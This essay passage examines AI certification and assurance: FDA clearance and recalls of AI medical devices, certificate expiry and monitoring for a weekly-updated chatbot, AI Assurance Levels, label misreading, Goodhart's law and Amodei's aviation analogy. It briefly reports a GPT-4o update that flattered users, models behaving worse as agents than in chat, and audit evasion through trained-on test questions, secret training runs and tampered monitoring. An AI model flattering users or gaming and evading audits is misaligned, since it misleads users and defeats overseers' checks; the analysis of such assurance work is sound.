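American medical devices offer a longer record. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts 1,357 AI devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 78% of them in radiology. Nearly all AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and evidence shows the device is as safe and effective as the older one.

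The older device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, so a gap in the evidence can pass from each device to the next. Suppose each new program for finding tumours misses one more tumour in every hundred than the program before it, a difference too small for its tests to reveal. After ten generations, the newest program would miss ten more in every hundred than the first, although each clearance had looked reasonable. This is a worst case, since real devices often improve from one generation to the next, but comparing each device only with its predecessor would not show whether performance was improving or declining over time. For a new type of device with no suitable predecessor, the FDA has another route, De Novo, in which the manufacturer has to show safety and effectiveness without relying on such a comparison.

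After clearance, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since retraining can easily do so, the FDA also accepts a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer asks for approval of future changes together with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a new version must achieve;
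3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

For a program that looks for strokes on brain scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner. Each new version would have to find at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. If a version passed, the manufacturer could release it without asking the FDA again. The manufacturer could not use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would be a new use.

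The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans at the end of 2024. TechTarget describes the guidance from that time as non-binding recommendations to simplify approval. The method resembles the EU's exception for planned changes, except that a public agency reads the American plan before the first sale. The manufacturer still does the later tests itself, and if it uses the same scans for every version, it may gradually fit the program to those scans.

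### What recalls of medical AI show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) compared the FDA's list of 950 AI devices with its recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%). These devices accounted for 182 recall events, because some had several recalls and one recall could cover several devices. Of these events, 43.4% happened within 12 months of clearance, about twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general.

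Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical field and whether clearance came before 2020. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another possible reason is that large companies sell more units, so more users can notice a fault.

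A later study gives weaker support for the link with validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one, but much of this gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated one-year recall risk was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely. The two studies also draw on much the same FDA list, so they are not independent checks on each other.

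Having a clinical study can mean little in any case. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had clinical studies, but only four of those studies came with details of their design.

A recall means that the manufacturer or the FDA found a problem serious enough to need correction or removal. The device may stay in use with a software patch. A recall doesn't prove that a patient was harmed, or that a better test before clearance would have found the fault. A device with no recalls may still be unsafe, because a wrong diagnosis can lead to a recall only if somebody notices it and traces it to the software.

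The recalls also provide limited evidence about updates. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 events to errors in diagnosis or measurement, 44 to delayed or lost functions, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical ones. That leaves at most two for the study's remaining category, changes after clearance. Manufacturers may have put some errors caused by updates in other categories, and Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that were not labelled as recalls. Still, the early recalls seem to reflect faults that clearance missed more than faults that later updates introduced.

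Changes in use may be a bigger problem, and they can happen without a software update. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the most common complaint about the 43 recalled devices, applying to 12 of them, was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected.

### Expiry, retesting, monitoring and withdrawal for weekly updates

Suppose a full assessment of the chatbot takes six weeks and costs €40,000. The table compares ways to keep its certificate up to date.

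| Method | What sets it off | What it can miss | Cost with weekly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry after one year | The calendar | Anything that changes during the year | €40,000 a year |
| Full retest of every version | Each update | New users and new jailbreaks between updates | About €2.1 million a year, with each result six versions late |
| Retest after an incident | A report of harm | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Nothing until an incident, then €40,000 and perhaps a suspended service |
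| Continuous monitoring | Nothing, because it runs all the time | Rare failures | About 17 hours of reading a week for 200 conversations |
| Withdrawal | A decision by the company, certifier or authority | Copies outside the company's control | Little for the company's own servers, but users lose the service |

Expiry dates are simple and make the company responsible for producing new evidence. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. One of them, Tinglong Dai, suggested in a statement quoted by Optometry Times (2025) that regulators could "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". Expiry dates suit a device that rarely changes. For the chatbot, which changes weekly, a one-year certificate would still cover 52 versions, and a one-week certificate would require fully retesting every version.

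Retesting after an incident directs the money to systems that have shown a problem, but it comes late. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. A chatbot with weekly updates would have gone through about 65 versions by then, and its maker might no longer be able to reproduce the fault. Retesting also depends on what counts as an incident. The EU Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A tenant who loses his flat after bad advice may not clearly fit any of these.

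Continuous monitoring is the only method in the table that can detect changes in users and attackers as they happen. If bad advice rises to 2% of conversations, a weekly sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing at least one case (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), but at 0.1% the chance is only 18%. Someone also has to read tenants' private conversations and know enough law to recognise wrong advice. Automated tests can help with each release, but they raise false alarms. If a healthy system fails the weekly test 5% of the time, the company has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm a year, and staff may learn to ignore the alarms.

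A company can withdraw a system quickly when it runs the system on its own servers. In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o three days after release because the model had started to flatter users excessively. The company later wrote that its automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, and that it had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI could restore the previous version because it had kept a copy. A developer that has published its model's weights can't withdraw the model this way, because other people have copies on their own computers.

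EU law distinguishes between withdrawal, which stops a system from reaching new customers, and recall, which takes it back from existing ones or disables it. A city that depends on a recalled chatbot needs a replacement, perhaps within a day, so an authority may hesitate to order a recall. Going back to an older version would be less disruptive, unless that reopened a security hole the update had closed.

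For a system updated weekly, combining methods makes more sense than relying on one. The company could run automated tests on every release, compare the results with those of the certified version, and have staff read a sample of real conversations. It would repeat the full assessment once a year, or sooner if a result went beyond limits agreed in advance. Using the figures above, this would require €40,000 for the assessment, about half of one employee's time, and the price of the automated tests. The certifier would also need a way to tell customers when it withdraws a certificate, because the copy in the housing office's file will not change.

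## Whether a certificate can keep the limits of the test behind it

The company could have given the housing official a different document in the first place, one that told her when to stop relying on it. A critic of certification would reply that no wording could have helped, because a certificate always drops the limits of the test. The argument has four premises:

1. A test result holds only under the conditions of the test.
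2. A certificate confers a status that a product either has or lacks.
3. People who rely on certificates read the status and not the report.
4. Once a pass is worth money, companies put their effort into passing.

If all four premises are true, buyers and courts will believe more than the test showed, and their error will grow as the certificate becomes more valuable. The premises describe the chatbot's certificate well, but it is less clear that they describe every possible certificate.

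### Results that hold only under stated conditions

The best objection to the claim that a certificate loses the limits of the test behind it is that a certificate can state its conditions, as an aircraft's approval does. Aviation regulators approve a type of aircraft together with its operating limits, such as a maximum weight and a speed it must never exceed. The flight manual lists the limits, and a red line on the airspeed indicator marks the maximum speed. Pilots learn in training what the line means, and US rules forbid them to fly outside the limits.

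The chatbot's certificate could list the version, the language and the filter in the same way. But the housing official has no red line in front of her, no training and no duty to stay within the limits. The company could build something like the red line into the software. For example, the chatbot could pass all conversations in Turkish to a member of staff until someone had tested it in that language. This limit would work even if the official never read the certificate.

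An accurate statement of scope can still mislead a reader who doesn't know what lies outside it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor is right about the part he examined, but that part is too little to judge the whole by. For example, an auditor may find a company's public product well controlled while its staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with them when it works as an agent over many steps. Or a company may protect its public service but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and thieves could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

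Brundage and colleagues want reports to list what the auditor left out and why, for instance because time ran out or the company denied access. The reason matters to a buyer because denied access is more worrying than a lack of time.

They also want certificates to lapse automatically. Each certificate would name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it is based on, and the changes that would require a new review. After such a change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the system again. Aviation organisations must similarly apply to amend their approval if a change means they no longer meet its requirements. For AI, however, there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require a new review, and even one new sentence in a system prompt can matter.

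Another advantage of automatic lapsing is that nobody has to take the status away. In 2011 the FDA withdrew its approval of the drug bevacizumab for breast cancer because studies had not confirmed a benefit. According to *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*, survivors were convinced that the drug had saved their lives and spoke up for it, while patients who had died could not testify. A certifier that withdrew the chatbot's certificate might likewise hear from satisfied tenants, but not from those who never learned that the chatbot's advice was wrong. If the certificate had stated its end date and conditions from the start, the company would have to make the case for a new one.

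### Yes-or-no status for buyers with different needs

A defender of simple certificates can argue that their yes-or-no form does no harm, because the official either signs the contract or doesn't, so someone has to turn the evidence into a yes or a no at some point.

People often make yes-or-no decisions from graded information. Given a 30% chance of rain, one person may reasonably take an umbrella and another leave it at home. Buyers of a chatbot that gave 300 clean replies in a test face a similar choice, because that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. At that rate, an office with 500 similar questions a month could get up to about five harmful replies, and its staff could check every reply before sending it. A city with 50,000 questions a month could get 500 harmful replies and couldn't check every reply. Each buyer can decide whether to accept that risk if the certificate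 gives the figure, but a certificate marked only "conforms" applies the standards committee's decision to both.

Drug uses can share a single approval status even when the evidence behind them differs. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA approved 42 uses of breast cancer drugs over two decades. Of these, 41% have been shown to lengthen patients' lives, by a median of 2.8 months, and 14% to improve their quality of life. All 42 uses had the same basic status when the FDA approved them.

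### The four AI Assurance Levels

Certifiers could also replace the single status with several grades. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can miss |
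|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of queries to several versions of a system, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the model's internals, test logs, safety documents and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
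| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Records of computing power show no secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that even well-funded experts do not know |

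When the paper appeared, only AAL-1 was achievable, and a few recent assessments had reached it. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if the industry invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought they might become possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

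The cost estimates are very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. The chatbot's maker could not afford this, but its laboratory could copy the most useful idea and write down what it took on trust. For instance, the laboratory assumed that the company had supplied the same version its customers would use. An AAL-2 auditor would check this by comparing a statistical signature of the tested model with one of the model in use.

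The levels grade confidence in the audit, not the safety of the model. An auditor could spend years inside a company and conclude at AAL-3 that its safeguards are very poor, while a company with excellent safeguards could have only an AAL-1 audit because it did not want to pay for more. A buyer who sees "Level 3" in an advertisement will probably read it as a safety grade. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state both the level and the conclusion, and an advertisement would need to do the same. Otherwise, the level would be one more status that companies could easily cite without the finding.

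### What people read into a label

The third premise is that people read the status and not the report, but there is little direct evidence on how people read AI certificates. The best comparison may be the padlock that web browsers used to show next to a site's address. It meant only that outsiders could not read or alter data travelling to or from the site, which could still belong to a thief.

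von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser. They showed each person a picture of an unfamiliar online shop, with the padlock, with a neutral icon in its place or with no icon. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% when there was no icon. At the end, everyone saw the padlock and ticked what it meant from a list. Only 11% ticked the secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% ticked it along with other promises, and 30% ticked only promises that the padlock did not make. About half of all respondents thought it meant that entering data on the site was safe.

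Among people who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The researchers then showed people a page explaining that the connection was secure. This reassured them, although the page had no information about whether the shop was honest.

The 89% figure for people who misread the padlock may be too high, because a list of plausible meanings can lead people to tick too many. The purchases were also imaginary, and more than half of those who saw the padlock did not mention it when giving their reasons. All three researchers worked at Google, which was already planning to remove the icon. Even so, many people misread a symbol they had probably seen thousands of times. An AI certificate will be less familiar, and its meaning is more complicated.

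The best objection to the third premise comes from medicine, where short explanations have helped. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin randomly gave 2,944 American adults one of three explanations about a pair of cholesterol drugs (Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011)). Many participants wrongly believed that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs, or only drugs without serious side effects. But brief explanations of what remained uncertain improved their choices, according to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*. Adding advice about what to do made no difference.

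In research published by the London School of Economics, Cherla found that two facts about a drug's approval affected people's decisions most. The approval's reliance on an unvalidated substitute measure, such as a change in a blood test instead of longer life, made a difference of 14.6 percentage points, and uncertainty about the size of the benefit made a difference of 12 points.

The extra information about the padlock probably failed to correct people because it repeated the good news in more detail. The drug explanations described something still unknown. If the same holds for AI certificates, the housing official will be reassured if she reads "tested with 300 questions under controlled conditions", but may change her decision if she reads "nobody has tested this in Turkish".

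Professionals, who may often be the ones reading a certificate, can also misread it. The patients whom Forrest and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on their doctors, as tenants rely on the housing office. But *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* cites research in which physicians often misjudged the strength of the evidence behind FDA decisions, and notes that regulators seldom communicate the uncertainties.

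A long document does not solve this either. European package leaflets list side effects and how often they occur, but not how often people have the same symptoms without the drug. Mühlbauer, Prinz and colleagues had earlier found that most health professionals wrongly attributed all the listed cases to the drug. Their 2018 study, *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, randomly gave 397 laypeople the standard leaflet or one of three alternatives, such as a "drug facts box" that sets out the figures in a table. The alternatives improved understanding. More pages of the same kind would not have given readers of the standard leaflet the missing comparison.

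*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews several studies of labels and seals, which have mixed results. One study found that seals on shopping websites increased users' trust, while a 2024 study of AI certification labels found no effect. A third study suggested that labels help a product people don't yet trust, but not one they already trust. In interviews about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), some people worried that technical scores would overwhelm or bore users, and one thought that most people probably don't care about properly understanding a system.

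If labels have little effect on trust, reading too much into them may do less harm than the padlock survey suggests. But an official who may buy only certified products has to act on the certificate even if it doesn't affect her trust. None of these studies tested purchasing officials. It would be fairly cheap to give a few hundred of them different versions of the same certificate and see which versions lead them to ask about Turkish.

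### When a pass becomes valuable

The fourth premise is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect what it was meant to measure. The padlock is an example of this too. Bitdefender reports that most phishing sites, which imitate honest sites to steal passwords, now use secure connections. They therefore qualify for the padlock, which makes their victims feel safer. This was one reason Google replaced the icon in Chrome in 2023.

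Working to pass a test can improve a product. If the laboratory tested the chatbot on realistic conversations about eviction, training it hard for the test would probably make its advice on eviction better.

The main objection to the premise is that a certifier can use secret questions, replace them regularly and punish companies that lie. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors run their tests in a protected environment where the company can't watch, and that the company promise not to keep the questions or train on them. They also suggest that auditors plant marked items that would later reveal whether the company broke its promise.

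These safeguards make cheating harder, but they have drawbacks. If the laboratory writes new questions every year and they turn out harder, an unchanged chatbot may fail. Examination boards repeat some questions from year to year to compare difficulty, but a repeated question is more likely to leak. Even a company that has never seen a question can learn from its results. If it fails, changes the filter and passes, it knows that the filter matters to the test.

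Liability for false claims deters a company from inventing a test or hiding that it trained on the questions. It does much less to deter true claims that people misunderstand. A phishing site with a padlock does have a secure connection, and the chatbot's maker did get 300 clean replies. A court could treat a true advertisement as deceptive if it was misleading, but only after someone had complained.

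The argument therefore shows only that listing a certificate's limits is not enough, not that certificates can never keep them. The limits also have to appear where the reader makes her decision, and the certificate has to lapse when they no longer hold.

### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has made a case for compulsory tests that depends little on how well buyers read certificates. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed that a qualified third party should test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. He used the US Federal Aviation Administration as his example, and compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs,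 which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or used.

Anthropic's CEO writes that in 2023 and 2024 a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so the company supported transparency rules instead. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would say Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Expensive compulsory tests could hurt smaller rivals, but that does not show that the tests would fail to find dangerous models.

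The comparison with aircraft is weaker for the tests than for the agency that oversees them.

Test flights alone cannot show that an aircraft meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which Levy and Perl borrowed for their car brake. By the rule of three, that would require three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead analyse how each part can fail and combine the results. No one has a comparable list of parts and failures for a large language model. Mathematical proofs about neural networks become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons and require full access to the network. European aviation bodies have a working group on how to certify neural networks in aircraft, so the industry Amodei uses as a model is still looking for a method itself.

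The standard for ordinary aircraft software is DO-178, which requires developers to trace and document their work from the first requirement to the final test. Levy and Perl say that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under it. That claim depends on what counts as a failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The software worked as specified, but the specification was dangerous. A chatbot can likewise pass every test in a standard that omits a hazard such as carbon monoxide.

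Investigators of a plane crash can usually recover the flight recorders, and they publish their findings. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash. Bad advice from a chatbot leaves no physical evidence of that kind, and the victim may never connect it with his loss. Amodei's proposal would help somewhat by requiring companies to report safety incidents promptly, but only incidents related to the four risks.

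An airliner can stay in production for decades, and its maker needs approval for changes to the design. Thousands of flights therefore provide evidence about nearly the same machine, whereas the chatbot changes every week.

Aviation engineers treat failures as random accidents. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't apply if an attacker can disable both at once, so aviation relies on separate security measures, such as airport screening, to stop people who want to cause a crash. In AI, two of Amodei's four risks mainly concern hostile users, and a model may help such a user build a weapon without malfunctioning.

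Amodei can reply that aviation didn't start with these advantages. The United States issued its first aircraft type certificate in 1927, when engineers knew far less about why aircraft crashed. Certification, accident investigation and better engineering then developed together over decades. This is a good reason to set up an agency before the tests are mature. But a passenger in 1927 would have been wrong to trust the certificate as much as passengers do today, and AI buyers are now closer to that early passenger's position.

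Much also depends on what happens when a test finds nothing. The FAA does not let a new type of aircraft carry passengers until its maker has shown that it meets the requirements. Amodei's text can be read as proposing a similar rule for AI, since he wants models that "do not meet high standards of safety" blocked. But in his list of proposals, the government acts if it determines that a model presents unacceptable risks. Tests can support that version much more easily, because one successful break-in is better evidence of danger than many failed attempts are of safety. Compulsory tests are therefore easier to defend as a way to stop dangerous releases than to approve safe ones, provided nobody advertises an unblocked model as "government-approved".

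Anthropic's accompanying framework contains a useful safeguard against this. According to a summary by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, say whether its reasoning is rigorous, and state any disagreement with its main claims. The developer could generally restrict what the evaluator publishes only to protect confidential information. Readers would then have an argument to examine, instead of knowing only that the system had been released. Amodei limits the comparison to "the current stage of the exponential". He thinks the most powerful systems may later resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and writes that stricter measures may then be necessary.

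### The chatbot's certificate, rewritten

The original certificate was valid for three years and stated that the chatbot conformed to the standard for safe conversational systems. A version that includes the limits of the test could still fit on one page. The chatbot, the dates and a few other details are invented.

| Line | Text of the certificate |
|---|---|
| Check this first | This certificate applies only to version 2.1, in English, with the content filter on and no connection to tenancy records. If your purchase differs in any of these, we have no test result for it. |
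| Result | The chatbot gave no harmful reply to 300 questions between 9 and 13 March 2026. The standard allows 1%. |
| What this supports | With 95% confidence, the same grader would mark fewer than 1 in 100 replies to similar questions as harmful. The true rate may not be zero. |
| Questions and grading | The laboratory wrote 300 different questions about leases and asked each in a new conversation. A second AI model graded the replies. No person checked its grades. |
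| Not tested | Emergencies, eviction, longer conversations, other languages, deliberate attacks, and whether the harmless replies were correct. |
| Taken on trust | The company told us that customers receive the same version as we did. |
| Attempts and payment | This was the company's first attempt. It paid for the test and could not change the result. |
| End | This certificate ends when the company changes the model, system prompt, filter or tools, and on 13 March 2027 at the latest. Our website shows whether it is still valid. |

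The first line is the most important, because it makes the limits part of the status. The official doesn't have to understand confidence levels to notice that the company is offering version 3.0. The line on what nobody tested names the missing evidence, as the drug explanations do. It's still a guess that officials would read the page this way, so the certifier should try it on some of them first.

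The official could infer from this certificate that an earlier version did well on simple questions in English, and that the company was willing to publish the limits of its test. She could infer nothing about how often the chatbot gives wrong advice that the grader considered harmless. The certificate is a reason to keep the company on her list, but not to sign. She could ask for a new test of version 3.0 in Turkish and Arabic with the tenancy records connected, or run her own 60 conversations.

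A court could infer more from the certificate, and some of it could hurt the company. Suppose the tenant with the carbon monoxide alarm had used version 3.0. If the law attached a presumption or a safe harbour to the certificate, the company could hardly claim it, because the certificate had ended with the first update. If the certificate were ordinary evidence, the judge could see without an expert that it covered neither this version nor emergencies. The tenant's lawyer could also use it to show that the company had known since March that nobody had tested the system on emergencies. If the city had received the same page, the company could answer that the city knew this too.

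The certificate would not decide the case. The chatbot would not necessarily fail in a situation that nobody had tested, and the tenant would still have to prove negligence. If he had used version 2.1 and asked a simple question about his deposit in English, the certificate would be fair evidence that the company had taken some care.

The company would probably prefer the original, because in a tender a page listing six untested things looks worse than a rival's one-line certificate, even if the rival tested less. The housing office could prevent this by putting the blank form into its tender documents and requiring every bidder to have it filled in, including the line on what nobody tested.
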